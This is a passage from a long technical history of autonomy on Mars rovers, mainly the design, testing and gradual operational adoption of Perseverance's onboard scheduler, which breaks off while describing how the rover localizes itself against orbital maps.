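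In March 2024, people took over the driving from AutoNav for two months because it could not find a way through. It was as fast on sol 1096 as it had been the week before, and it had three years of successful driving behind it. The planners used the two months to find out which limits were too strict, and went back to AutoNav once the rover reached ground it could handle. This is close to what Lee and See mean by calibrated trust, because the planners relied on the software where it worked, and its failure in one kind of terrain did not stop them from using it in others.

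The team also relaxed its limits in steps, which the need for speed does not explain. It raised the tilt limit from 16 to 20 degrees and later, only after simulations, to 24. It kept the independent stop at 25 degrees in case the planner was wrong. During the campaign, the team went from planning single drives to planning three sols at a time, and then to planning drives without knowing where they would start. After the reset on sol 390, the rover's first drive was 202 meters, and the team returned to three-sol plans two sols later.

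The team persisted with AutoNav partly for practical reasons. At the 43 meters per drive that people managed in 2024, though on much harder ground, the route to the delta would have taken about 112 drives instead of 24. That was a good reason to restart AutoNav after a fault, even if the fault had shaken the team's confidence. The reset also came from a bug in the flight software rather than a bad steering decision, so it was weak evidence of whether AutoNav could find a safe path.

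Planners had good reason to trust AutoNav on Curiosity but mostly left it off because it was slow. None of the rovers had a fast driving program that planners considered unsafe. JPL tested ENav in simulation while developing it and kept its safety check conservative, so the drivers never had to decide how much risk to accept in return for speed.

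## An onboard scheduler for Perseverance: how it works and how it was tested, 2016 to 2023

AutoNav made Perseverance's drives faster, but people on Earth still decided when each drive would start and how long it could last. They set these times in a master sequence, a fixed list of commands that woke the rover, shut it down and started each block of work, such as a drive or a set of pictures. Every earlier Mars rover had also run on a master sequence, and Perseverance used one until October 2023.

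Planners could not predict exactly how long a block would take, because the time needed for a picture depends on the light and the time for a drive depends on the terrain. They therefore added spare time, called margin, to each block, followed by a "cleanup" that stopped anything still running before the next block began. According to *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022), planners allowed so much time for tasks that an overrun canceled the next one in fewer than one plan in 100.

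Suppose planners predict that a drive will take 60 minutes and add 15 minutes of margin and 5 of cleanup. If the drive takes 43 minutes, the next task still starts at minute 80. For 37 minutes the rover stays awake and uses energy while doing almost nothing.

### What fixed times cost Curiosity

JPL measured this waste on Curiosity. For *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (2016), Gaines, Doran and colleagues compared plans with what the rover did during three science campaigns covering 67 sols, and held 13 interviews with scientists and engineers. According to Parjan and Gaines, the main result was that tasks took an average of 28% less time than planners had predicted. Other JPL papers on the same records report that tasks ended "more than 20%" early, or 32% early in a statistical model built from those records. The number depends on the method, but planners were clearly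 allowing far more time than most tasks needed.

In the Pahrump Hills campaign, the first of the three, Curiosity had enough unused energy and idle time for an estimated 72 more hours of work over 19 sols, or almost four hours a sol. The estimates for the other two campaigns were 62 hours and about 70 hours.

A scheduler could not have recovered all of this. Chi, Chien and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding a Scheduler in Execution for a Planetary Rover*, point out that finishing a task early doesn't help if the next task needs a motor that is still cold, if a longer task is running alongside, or if the next task cannot start before a certain time. The study also left out drilling campaigns.

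*A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) gives more weight to time lost waiting for the team on Earth than to time lost to margin. It reports that late data restricted the team's plans on 41% of Curiosity's sols. A scheduler could do little about those waits, because it cannot choose new rocks or look at new pictures for the scientists.

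Perseverance had to collect rock samples on a tight timetable and needed to get more done per sol than Curiosity. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) reports an estimate that onboard scheduling would shorten the rover's main mission by about 70 sols. JPL began developing the scheduler in 2016. Simple Planner is the whole system, including the tools on Earth, and the On Board Planner is the part that runs on the rover.

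### How the planner builds a schedule

Operators send the rover a plan file instead of a master sequence. For each task, the file gives a priority, a range of allowed times, a predicted length and energy use, and any conditions that involve other tasks. It also sets limits on the battery's charge. People still choose the tasks and write the commands inside each one. The onboard planner decides when each task starts, when to switch on heaters and when the rover sleeps.

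It builds a schedule as follows:

1. It reads the rover's current state, including the battery's charge, and puts in the radio sessions, which it cannot move, and any tasks that are about to start.
2. It takes the remaining task with the highest priority and removes every start time at which the task would break a rule, for example because another task was using the same instrument.
3. If the task needs warm motors or instruments, it adds heating before and during the task. Neighboring tasks can share heating.
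4. It removes start times that would drain the battery too far, and works out when the rover must be awake.
5. It places the task at one of the times that are left. If there are none, it leaves the task out.
6. It moves on to the next task and never goes back to change one it has already placed.

Suppose a 30-minute camera task may start at any time from 10:00 to 12:00, but another task is using the camera from 10:40 to 11:10. Step 2 leaves start times from 10:00 to 10:10 and from 11:10 to 12:00. The energy check then narrows these further, because Perseverance uses more power when awake than its plutonium source produces, so it has to nap during the day to recharge.

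Heating is harder to schedule because its duration depends on when it starts. A motor needs a longer warm-up in the early morning than at noon. To limit the number of cases, the planner treats the temperature as constant within blocks of 10 or 15 minutes.

The planner saves a great deal of computing by never revisiting its decisions, but it can miss a schedule that would have worked. If a high-priority task takes the 10:00 slot, a task that can run only at 10:00 is lost, even if moving the first by half an hour would have made room for both. According to Gaines (2022), in *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner*, a program on Earth reduces this problem by looking for a good order of priorities before the plan is sent to the rover. But an order that suits the expected conditions may not suit the actual conditions that sol, which is why Gaines and colleagues describe setting priorities as "quite challenging".

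### Small shifts and new schedules

Calculating a schedule can take tens of seconds, so a separate program, the Plan Controller, runs the current schedule and checks it about once a second. The controller can make small changes without waiting for a new schedule. If the rover is idle and the next task is ready, the controller starts it early. If a task is not ready, perhaps because a motor is still too cold, the controller delays it. If the delay becomes too long, the controller drops the task and the planner tries to reschedule it.

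For bigger changes, the planner calculates a new schedule. It does this when a task fails, when the rover cancels a task, or when a task ends much earlier or later than expected. It also calculates one when the rover wakes up, when a new plan begins, and about once an hour while the rover is awake. During the calculation, the rover keeps following the old schedule. The planner leaves a short period just ahead unchanged, called the commit window, to avoid giving a task a start time that has already passed.

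Operators attach conditions to tasks, and these determine what happens after a failure. Suppose the rover is to photograph the ground ahead from 10:00 to 10:20, drive until 11:50, and then photograph its new surroundings. Operators require the first pictures to have "completed with success" before the drive can start. They require the drive only to have "finished" before the last pictures, and a drive that stops halfway counts as finished, so the rover can still take them.

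A camera fault at 10:12 prevents the rover from completing any of its three tasks. The fault ends the first set of pictures, and the planner calculates a new schedule without the drive, whose condition can no longer be met. The planner also leaves out the last pictures, because they depend on the drive finishing.

Operators can prevent this by changing the last condition to "finished or not scheduled". If the drive is dropped from the schedule, the last pictures then become eligible, and the rover photographs its current location, assuming the camera works again. If nothing fails, the rover still waits until after the drive to take them.

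Parjan and Gaines describe tests of several such chains. In one, an engineer sent a command that made a task fail. The task that needed its success disappeared from the schedule, while two later tasks with the looser condition still ran. Another test covered a rule about tasks that are missing from the plan. If a task is to run only when task X is "not scheduled", and X is missing from the current plan and the two before it, the planner treats the condition as unmet, even though X is not scheduled. As a result, a mistyped task number should block a task instead of letting it run.

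### Choosing a design that engineers could check

The planner shares a 133 MHz processor with about 90 other programs, some of which keep the rover safe. Its designers had to show that it would always finish its calculation and would not slow the others down too much.

Reich and Chien describe how the engineers wrote a formula for the amount of computing a schedule would need. One part of the formula grows with the cube of the number of tasks, so doubling the tasks makes that part eight times larger. The engineers then proved that the program must stop by showing that the size of the input limits the work in every part of the program.

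One early part of the program did not fit this proof because it searched for a heater's start time by repeated approximation, and nobody could guarantee how many rounds that would take. The engineers replaced the search with a lookup table, which always takes the same time.

The planner does not reconsider tasks it has already placed, which keeps a run under an estimated 30 seconds, with an upper estimate of 60 seconds. A plan can contain up to 100 tasks, but the planner considers only some of them at a time and adds others as tasks finish. There is also a limit on how often it can run. In its first year on Mars, a run took six seconds on average, according to *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025).

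The engineers also had to decide whether the planner or AutoNav should get the processor first. At a low priority, the planner would have taken too long to respond when something changed, but at a higher one it could have held up a drive while it calculated. They ranked it above AutoNav and accepted the occasional delay because the planner would run only after significant events.

JPL gave up some useful features because of the work needed to test them. It had built a model that predicted how long each run would take, which would have let the rover shorten the commit window when the calculation was easy. Reich and Chien write that the gain was not worth the extra code and checking. The planner flew with a fixed window, and the Plan Controller recovers some of the lost time by starting tasks early. JPL also dropped a check on how much data the rover was storing, in this case because it would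 have saved too little. It cut the number of planned releases from three to two.

The first release was limited. Tasks ran mostly in the order people had planned, and the planner closed the gaps between them so that the rover could sleep sooner. JPL called this the "accordion". The planner could not use the energy saved to add tasks until the second release.

### Keeping the planner inside existing limits

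JPL also limited the damage a planning mistake could do. The planner can only start sequences that people have written, much as the master sequence did. It cannot directly move a motor or operate a camera, and it has no control over radio sessions. Its requests for the rover to sleep go through the same program as requests from Earth, and that program rejects any that would make the rover miss a radio session.

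The older fault protection still runs underneath the planner. It monitors temperatures, power and the battery, and blocks tasks that would conflict. JPL designed it to catch human mistakes, and it works the same way whether a bad command comes from a person or from the planner. Engineers added monitors for battery charge and for errors in the plan.

This arrangement made the tests less critical, because a flaw in the planner would usually have to get past a second check before it could harm the rover. It protects the rover better than the science, because a planner that wrongly left out a task would break no safety limit.

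### The test campaign

The team had hoped to start using Simple Planner within 90 days of landing, but JPL paused the project in April 2020, three months before launch, and resumed it in May 2022. Testing of the flight software had begun in October 2021. By then Perseverance had been working on Mars for eight months under master sequences, so the engineers could base their tests on real plans and measurements.

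They used four testbeds. Plansim was new, and the rover's team already had the other three.

| Testbed | What is real | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | Only the planner's own code | Trying out test ideas quickly |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Most of the official tests |
| Mission System Testbed | Flight software and rover computers | Timing, and heating while the rover sleeps |
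| Vehicle System Test Bed | The complete rover, on Earth | Whole-system tests with real drives and pictures |

Parjan and Gaines describe the testing process. Engineers turned the goals for the release into written requirements and listed the tests needed to verify each one. After reviewing a test with the software's developers, they tried it on Plansim and corrected it. Then they ran the final version, usually on the Workstation Testset, and recorded everything. An engineer checked the results for anything unexplained, and the leaders of the test team had to approve the report before it counted.

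The team tested the first release against its 154 requirements with 32 groups of tests, and resolved all 57 anomalies the tests exposed. In 2025, Reich and Chien gave slightly different totals of 139 requirements, 182 test cases in 35 groups, and 59 problem reports. They probably included later work, and may have defined a requirement differently.

In some "resolved" cases, the team left the software unchanged, as on Deep Space 1, and wrote a flight rule telling operators to avoid the situation. Such a rule works only if operators remember it or their tools enforce it.

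Several of the most serious anomalies involved heating. The planner must handle heaters that stay on while the main computer sleeps and motors that are only partly warm when the schedule changes. Engineers created these cases by giving the software made-up temperatures and altering its heating tables.

System tests also showed that plans for several sols would need more tasks than expected. JPL had planned the method for handling long task lists for the second release, but moved it to the first. Engineers then tested the planner with 20 tasks, letting it consider 10 at a time. They marked one task as impossible because its allowed time had passed, and confirmed that it did not take one of the 10 places.

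After the software passed, the team repeated a large share of the tests on a new version of the flight software that included the corrections.

### Why scenarios were not enough

JPL had already tested onboard planners on satellites. Its software on Earth Observing One (EO-1) analyzed images and rearranged the satellite's work to take more pictures. IPEX, a small satellite that flew for about 14 months from 2013, used the same planner to schedule image processing.

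To test both EO-1 and IPEX, engineers relied largely on scenarios, which are simulated runs of a typical stretch of the mission. They began with the expected values, then varied them, then varied the task outcomes too. For EO-1, they also did a safety review of more than 80 ways wrong operations could harm the satellite (Chien, 2022, *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*). *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes a layered design with redundant safeguards, which resembles the protection later placed around Perseverance's planner. IPEX was easier to test because it did not steer itself and its computer ran Linux, so the computer behaved much like an ordinary workstation.

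Reich and Chien say this approach would not work for Perseverance because the rover is far more complex than a satellite, conditions vary more on Mars than in orbit, and a rover's tasks are less predictable. A rock may end a drive early, while a satellite usually takes its pictures on time.

The team spent most of its effort on tests of single abilities, such as heating or waking up, and used scenarios as a supplement. A targeted test can force an event that might never happen in a realistic scenario, such as a task failing just after the planner has committed to the next one. But two abilities can each pass their own tests and still interfere with each other, which scenarios are better at revealing.

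### Replaying real plans

To create the scenarios, the engineers converted plans that Perseverance had carried out between sols 100 and 600 into plan files, covering drives, distant and close-up measurements, and sampling. They also had records of how long tasks had taken, how cold the hardware had been and how much charge the battery had held. They replayed the rapid drive to the delta in spring 2022 with the planner in control to estimate how much farther the rover would have gone and how much energy it could have saved. These runs tested the planner's behavior as well as measuring its benefits.

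The team had also intended to run formal Monte Carlo tests, in which a computer runs the same plan many times with randomly chosen task lengths, temperatures and other conditions. It dropped them because, according to Reich and Chien, real plans and data had taken their place. They add that the tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing, when no such plans or data existed.

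The argument is reasonable for typical sols. Real records include combinations of cold, delay and low charge that an engineer might not think to simulate. But each plan played out only one way on Mars, so replaying it shows only how the planner handles that course of events. A thousand random variations would show what happens if the drive ends ten minutes later or the battery is a little lower. People had also written those plans for a master sequence, with generous gaps between tasks, so the plans may not resemble the ones operators would write once they could rely on the planner.

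Random variation helped JPL shape the planner but was not part of its formal tests. When Chi and colleagues compared ways of triggering a new schedule, they drew task lengths at random, using Curiosity's records. Engineers also built the operations team a prototype that simulated many possible outcomes of a plan.

### What the tests could not cover

There are far too many possible sols to test them all. If a plan has ten tasks, and each can end early, on time, late or in failure, there are 4¹⁰ combinations of outcomes, or just over a million, even without varying the temperature or the battery. Each combination could lead to a different schedule. The engineers chose the 182 test cases using their judgment about what mattered.

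Chien points out that testing can find bugs but cannot prove that none are left. In surveys Chien cites, even very carefully checked software, such as the space shuttle's, had about 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code after release, and leading companies' software had about 0.2. At those rates, the On Board Planner, with about 45,000 lines, would have flown with between four and nine defects.

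Mathematical proof could in principle go further than testing. After Remote Agent's flight, model checking found the deadlock that thousands of test runs had missed. But a proof requires an exact description of correct behavior, and that description may itself contain mistakes. Checking every possible order of events also becomes impractical when a program has to track time, heat and energy together. JPL used automatic code analyzers on the planner and proved that the program always stops, but that proof does not show that the planner's schedules are good.

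Three of the four testbeds simulated the heaters and the battery. The fourth, the Vehicle System Test Bed, has real ones but does not operate in Martian cold. This made the most troublesome part of the software one of the hardest to test under real conditions.

Gaines counts five anomalies involving the planner's code in its first year of use. The rover missed a task in two of them. In one of those two, the team started a plan through an orbiter's radio link, which was unusual, and the planner rejected the file.

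## Handing Perseverance's daily schedule to the planner, 2022 to 2026

JPL's tests could show that the planner's code worked, but not that Perseverance's operators could work with it. The operators were used to setting each task's start time, and would now learn when a task had run only after it happened. They had to get used to this in the middle of the rover's mission.

No earlier Mars rover team had made this change, so Perseverance's team had no one else's experience to learn from. In 2007, engineers proposed both an onboard scheduler and AEGIS for Spirit and Opportunity, but JPL approved only AEGIS. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that Curiosity's designers considered a scheduler and left it out.

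*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes the planner's introduction as "crawl, walk, run". The team would start with trials on Earth and Mars, move to a first release that kept tasks in order, and then adopt a second that gave the planner more freedom. Waldram helped test the planner and later led the Simple Planner project.

### Rehearsals on Earth, then three trials on Mars

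The first rehearsals used OPTIMISM, Perseverance's full-size twin. In July 2022 the planner ran a plan of pictures and other measurements taken from a distance. In November the team rehearsed the whole planning cycle over four days. They looked a few sols ahead, wrote a plan, ran it on OPTIMISM, examined the data and planned again. The plan they ran included an AutoNav drive, the first drive with the planner in control.

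Between May and July 2023, the team carried out three first-time activities on Mars:

1. The planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes. It built a schedule, started tasks early and late, and stopped tasks that ran too long. The team also tested switching off a plan.
2. The planner handled radio sessions, put the rover to sleep and woke it, and warmed up hardware, sometimes while the main computer was asleep.
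3. The planner ran the rover for a whole sol, with real engineering and science tasks.

The tasks in the first two trials were dummies that moved no hardware, so a badly timed one could not have damaged anything by itself. The second trial carried more risk because a rover that sleeps at the wrong time can miss a radio session. The existing check on sleep requests guarded against that.

All three trials succeeded, but only one included real work, so they give little evidence of how often the planner would fail. According to Waldram, they were mainly meant to check that testbed results, most of them from software simulations, also held on the real rover. Engineers had prepared the three plans well in advance and slotted them into the normal planning process, so the trials did not test whether the team could write such a plan in a single shift.

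In a readiness test from August 2 to 14, the staff worked to a normal day's timetable with their usual tools, and OPTIMISM stood in for the rover. They wrote a plan, OPTIMISM carried it out, and they used the data to plan the next sol. JPL rarely attempts such a test while a mission is under way, and the team had to fit it into days with no regular planning.

The test met 18 of its 19 objectives and only partly met the other, which was to keep hardware warm during the change from one plan to the next. Heating had also caused several of the worst problems in the software tests. Six objectives concerned training, such as understanding how the new method differed from the old one. Waldram marks all six as met but does not say how the team measured understanding.

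On August 25 the operators began planning with constraints, such as the times when a task was allowed to run. A master sequence controlled the rover for another six weeks, so that the staff could get used to the new kind of plan before the planner took over on Mars.

### What people had to learn

The staff already had some experience with the planner's logic because, since landing, they had arranged the rover's tasks with Copilot, a ground-based program that used the same scheduling algorithms. Engineers had also changed how master sequences stopped unfinished tasks, so that the old method worked more like the planner.

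Hazelrig and colleagues, who include operations engineers as well as the planner's developers, still found that operators needed to see the planner at work before they fully trusted it. One seminar was enough to teach a simple idea, but a harder one also needed new software to reduce the work. Experienced people might expect the planner to choose the time of day that needed the least heating, but it usually started a task as early as the plan allowed, even if that wasted energy. Trainers therefore taught operators to expect an early start nine times out of ten, and engineers wrote a ground-based tool to choose better time limits.

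Between April and September 2023, the team also held seven table-top exercises to practice with the planning tools without running the flight software. In the first, they wrote limits for three types of plan. In June they planned three sols using most of the instruments, and in August they practiced switching from the new method to the old one and back. One of the last exercises covered a sol on which the rover would collect a rock sample.

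In July more than 150 staff took part in "flight school", seven live sessions with over 10 hours of material. They learned how to write and check plans, and what to do when something went wrong. The team also created a temporary role, the On Board Planner Chair. An expert served in this role in both the groups that wrote commands and those that evaluated the results, and helped colleagues understand why the planner had done what it did. After about six months, other engineers took over the role's duties.

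To persuade the scientists, the Simple Planner team met the instrument teams every week from February to May 2023 to go through the changes. The team told them that they would still decide what each task did and when it was allowed to happen, that the planner would not make their science worse, and that the energy savings would matter more as the rover's plutonium source weakened. In their acknowledgments, Hazelrig and colleagues named Raymond Francis "Salesman of the Year". Francis had led the engineering of AEGIS for Curiosity, so some of the scientists had probably already used software that Francis introduced.

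The promise about control was accurate but incomplete, because the planner also drops any task that no longer fits. Scientists could already lose a measurement under a master sequence when an earlier task ran late. The cause was harder to see with the planner, because its choice depended on the battery, the temperature and every other task in the plan.

The engineers worried that they would lose the scientists' trust if a measurement was taken at the wrong time. At first, if several tasks ran together, the software on Earth allowed them to start only at times that suited all of them. For example, if one picture could be taken between 10:00 and 12:00 and another between 11:00 and 13:00, they could be taken together only between 11:00 and 12:00. Hazelrig and colleagues write that this felt "draconian", and the scientists and instrument teams accepted a looser rule that was expected to work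 99% of the time.

### What interviews with operators found

Before the planner was in use, researchers at JPL and California State University, Northridge, studied how rover operators work together. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (Chan, Argueta and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews of 45 to 90 minutes with ten people who had worked on Curiosity, six of whom had also worked on Perseverance. The researchers sorted the quotations by theme and kept only themes that recurred across several people.

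About 40% of the quotations dealt with translating between scientists and engineers, 31% with keeping the group focused and on time, and 28% with keeping everyone informed. The choice of people probably influenced these shares, since seven of the ten had coordinating roles. Nine of the ten worked at JPL.

The study did not measure trust in the planner, which none of its ten participants had used in operations. Chan and colleagues predicted that operators would trust an autonomous system more if it could judge risks accurately, explain them clearly and consider the wider mission. They also expected missions to need specialists to mediate between scientists and the software, as some staff already did between scientists and engineers, but warned against relying on any one specialist. JPL's temporary expert role fits this advice well, although the rollout accounts do not show that the study inspired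 it.

The planner only partly meets the interviewers' conditions. Its engineers had to work around limits in the existing software and hardware, and operators cannot see those workarounds. As a result, Hazelrig and colleagues admit, the rover sometimes seems to disobey the laws of physics. For the first six months, an expert in the room had to explain what the software did not.

Chan and colleagues also found that scientists work out what they want gradually, by talking through possible plans with one another. They criticized research on automated planning for assuming that people can fully state their goals in advance. Hazelrig and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that users "already know what they want" and need persuading to state it early. Simple Planner kept the daily planning meetings, so it can work even if Chan and colleagues are right. The scientists can change their minds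 until the team sends the plan, and after that the planner needs only the outcome of their discussion.

### The first release and the conditions for going back

The planner took over routine operations on October 5, 2023, with its first release, which could change the timing of tasks but not their order.

Some colleagues had told the team that it would never use the planner to collect samples, because sampling was too complex and risky. Perseverance first collected a sample under the planner one week after the switch. Saving energy helped sampling more than most work, because the rover could recharge sooner and move on, especially if an attempt failed. The team might have waited longer to use the planner for sampling if the benefit had been smaller.

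Hazelrig and colleagues rate the risk at the start as higher than under the old method, which had decades of use on Mars behind it, including two and a half years on Perseverance. They had written down what would make them go back. Most of the conditions concerned the staff's workload:

- A 10-hour shift was acceptable on the first day, if the causes looked temporary.
- If planning a single sol kept taking 8 to 8.5 hours, the team would reconsider.
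- The team would decide by Thursday whether to use the planner for Friday's three-sol plan.
- It would also reconsider if temporary fixes piled up, or if problems with the simulator left commands without proper checks.

The threshold for going back was much lower for heating. According to the notes, the team would probably do so if the thermal behavior "even so much as looks at us weirdly".

The workload conditions never forced the team to return to its earlier way of planning. By January 2025, planning took 6.5 hours on average, though the mission had originally aimed for five. Hazelrig and colleagues put single-sol plans at under six hours and say that planning had become about an hour shorter since the switch, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

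### More freedom from May 2024

The team began lifting the restrictions in steps, and by May 2024, seven months after the switch, it was using all the features it wanted. JPL had laid off staff that February, and Perseverance's robotics team was still recovering.

Waldram says the team came to trust the planner once operators were used to the new limits, engineers had checked that their tools encoded those limits correctly, and the mission had gained time and energy. In Waldram's words, the conclusion was "this thing works and it's better than what we had before". Waldram gives no failure rate or number of trouble-free sols that the planner had to reach before the team relaxed its rules. The rules had also become a drawback, because they limited what the rover could do with the energy it saved.

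The second release changed three things. First, the planner could reorder tasks, as long as it respected the conditions that people had set.

Second, drives could run for longer. Under the first release, if a set of pictures expected to take an hour took 40 minutes, the drive that followed would start 20 minutes early and also end 20 minutes early. Now planners can let the drive run until a fixed time of day, so it gains those 20 minutes, or about 30 meters at AutoNav's average of about 92 meters an hour. The battery must not fall below 40% of its capacity, and the calculations on Earth usually underestimate how much charge it will have. So planners can allow for a longer drive than those calculations would justify, and the rover stops if the charge falls too low.

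Third, scientists could mark tasks as optional. The team leaves these out when it checks on Earth whether the rover will have enough energy, and the planner runs them if time and energy remain. Atmospheric scientists use them for measurements they want at about the same time every day. Once, the rover recorded a dust devil movie two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for catching dust devils, and a scientist wrote that "optional" was "our friend".

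The team also relaxed a check done on Earth. It had originally intended to simulate many possible versions of each sol before sending a plan, but now simulates only the most likely one and deals with problems as they arise. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that the operating rules leave few ways for a sol to turn out very differently from the simulation. Most cameras work only in daylight, for example, and several instruments share a mast and cannot run at the same time. The rover's own protections also remain in place.

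Some restrictions stayed because of the hardware. Turning one of the sample-handling arm's heaters on and off puts extra load on the arm, so the team forces the rover to stay awake through several consecutive tasks. Waldram also lists SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic compounds, as an exception because it works only within a narrow range of temperatures and tolerates changes in heating poorly. Chien cites SHERLOC as an example of how the planner improves science, because the rover can start heating it later on a warm day to avoid overheating it. Both accounts could be right if the team allows the heating to shift only a little.

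Usefulness probably influenced which features the team switched on more than trust did. The team had ranked the planner's features by how much time, energy and science they would add. Automatic sleeping and waking came first, reordering sixth, optional tasks seventh and preferred start times eighth. The mission does not intend to switch on preferred start times, because the benefit would not justify the work of testing them and writing procedures.

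### Faults under the planner

By January 29, 2025, the planner had run 257 plans covering 429 sols. In that time, the mission filed 159 anomaly reports, 25 of which (about 16%) involved Simple Planner. That count covers problems with any part of the new system, including the tools on Earth. Far more of the problems turned up on the ground than on Mars.

Six of the 25 reports involved failed tasks. Waldram attributes one to the planner's flight software, three to errors in the heating information that the team sends to the planner, one to both, and one to a problem with a tool on Earth. The two cases involving the flight software are probably the two missed tasks that Gaines counted in the planner's first year.

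Heating caused more failures on Mars than the planner's code did, as the team had feared. The heating information came from new scripts, and people still had to check their output by hand. The planner could also drop a task if its motors were too cold to start within the allowed time. When a heated task has less than 15 minutes of leeway, software on Earth now adds a dummy task that wakes the rover and starts the heating about 20 minutes early. This uses some of the energy the planner is meant to save, but it makes a dropped task less likely.

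By Chien's account, none of these faults had sent the mission back to master sequences as of September 2025. Perseverance had used those sequences again only for planned reasons, such as software updates and solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars and disrupts communication. The team kept the old method working and had rehearsed switching in both directions, so it could have gone back for a few sols without much trouble. Going back permanently would have been much harder, with two sets of tools to maintain.

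The heating faults are the best evidence that the operators' trust had grown. In October 2023 the team expected to go back to scheduling without the planner at the first sign of odd thermal behavior. Over the next 16 months it traced several failures to heating but kept the planner on. The plan to go back may have applied only to the first few weeks, and the failures did not threaten the rover. But if the team had still been as nervous as its notes suggest, it would at least have switched the planner off while it investigated.

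The account by Hazelrig and colleagues is more frank about this than the others from JPL. They write that new kinds of failure shook experienced operators' confidence because these were harder to recognize and fix than a simple command error. In their view, people tolerated this only because the benefits were large, and a team needs "a lot of goodwill" before an autonomous system goes wrong. On this account, the saved energy and longer drives made up for the team's trouble and also gave it reason to be patient with the planner's faults.

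### How much more the rover gets done

Most of the people who have published results from the planner built it, tested it or introduced it. The closest thing to a users' account comes from the rover drivers. Verma and colleagues report that the planner has run every robotic activity since routine use began on sol 934, and that the energy it saved left more time for driving and sampling. One of the paper's 12 authors had also worked on the planner.

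JPL's running totals show heavy use:

| | By January 29, 2025 | By September 25, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 |
| Times the planner calculated a schedule | 6,917 | 10,688 |
| Tasks carried out | 7,810 | 11,864 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 |

In both periods, the planner revised its schedule about 16 times and ran about 18 tasks per sol. The totals do not include these counts for sols before October 2023, so they cannot show an improvement. Sampling slowed. Of the 28 samples Perseverance had collected by September 2024, at least 24 were collected before the planner took over. The slower pace reflects the route and the mission's priorities far more than the software.

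In Chien's informal analysis of more than 300 sols beginning with sol 1319, the rover completed 96% of its optional tasks. The completed tasks added about 7.7% to those the team had required, or a little over one extra task per sol at 18 tasks a sol.

A success rate of 96% also suggests that the estimates made on Earth are too cautious. If optional tasks almost always fit, then with a better estimate of the rover's energy the team could probably have planned many of them as ordinary tasks. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the mission still uses three different models of the rover's power and has not reconciled them. Part of the 7.7% may therefore make up for poor forecasts, which JPL could have improved without an onboard planner.

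Some of the saved energy is not useful, because the rover has to get rid of the excess once its battery is full. The planner does this by keeping the main computer awake, which drains the battery further than the older method of sending the excess through resistors. According to Chien, the planner helps most by leaving the rover with more charge at the end of its work. The rover then needs fewer sols just for recharging, so it can finish a series of linked tasks, such as those leading up to a sample, in fewer sols. The 7.7% does not include that benefit.

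The record drive of June 2025 shows how hard it is to separate the planner's effect from other improvements. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, credit the operations team for making sure the rover could start as soon as its motors were warm and drive until late in the day without the Sun shining into its cameras. Early starts are one of the planner's main advantages, but the drive also depended on AutoNav, the route and careful timing of the rover's heading relative to the Sun.

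In October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported a paper's finding that the planner had raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. A day later, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), who had all worked on the system, wrote in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the rover's idle time had fallen "significantly" since the switch.

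A gain of more than 10% is plausible despite Chien's lower figure of 7.7%, if the sols saved on recharging make up the difference. But a simple comparison of the rover before and after October 2023 would be unreliable, because over the same period Perseverance climbed out of its crater onto steeper ground, its drivers changed AutoNav's limits, and JPL cut its staff. JPL's earlier forecast that the planner would shorten the main mission by about 70 sols cannot be checked, because the planner did not enter service until the first extended mission.

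JPL could make a fairer comparison from its own records. Before the switch, engineers replayed old plans with the planner in control. They could now do the reverse by taking plans the planner has run since October 2023 and calculating what a master sequence would have achieved with the same task lengths, temperatures and battery charge. Experienced operators would have to write the master sequences, because careless ones would make the planner look better than it is.

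## Position fixes without Earth and drive routes written by an AI model, 2024 to 2026

The onboard planner gave Perseverance more time to drive, but the farther the rover drives, the less certain its position becomes. Visual odometry measures each step with a small error, and the errors add up. Mars has no satellite navigation system to correct them.

As the uncertainty in the rover's position grows, the software enlarges the planners' keep-out zones and shrinks their keep-in zones. On sol 385, the enlarged keep-out zones closed the gap between two craters. In *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover*, Verma, Nash and colleagues (2024) describe a 655.8-meter drive over sols 717 to 719 in which the uncertainty grew from zero to 32.92 meters, about 5% of the distance.

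Until 2026, only people could reset this uncertainty. After each drive, the rover sent a panorama to Earth. Mapping specialists matched it with pictures from HiRISE, the sharpest camera orbiting Mars, and the team sent the rover its position with instructions for its next drive. This process could take a day or more, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026).

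People had done this job since 2004. Verma and colleagues write that automating it had not been urgent, because AutoNav on earlier rovers typically covered only tens of meters per sol. Once AutoNav could drive hundreds of meters, position uncertainty became one of the main limits on a drive. The team never planned more than three sols of driving without checking the rover's position.

### How the rover finds itself on a map

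Global localization lets the rover do the specialists' matching itself. Nash, Dwight and colleagues (2024), in *Censible*, describe the method:

1. The rover works out which way it is facing from the position of the Sun. The software then has to find only how far its position is off to the north or south and to the east or west.
2. The mast cameras take a full circle of pictures, usually five stereo pairs.
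3. The software evens out differences in brightness, such as the dark edges that a wide-angle lens leaves.
4. It calculates the position of each point on the ground. It drops points closer than 3 meters, which may show the rover or its shadow, and points beyond 40 meters, which are imprecise. It arranges the rest into a view from above, made of 25-centimeter squares like those of the HiRISE map.
5. It compares each square's brightness with that of its eight neighbors and records only whether the square is brighter than each one. This is a census transform. Where a rock hid the ground, the software leaves a gap that does not count against a match.
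6. It slides this view across the orbital map in 25-centimeter steps, up to 30 meters in each direction from the rover's estimated position. That makes 240 × 240, or 57,600, possible positions.
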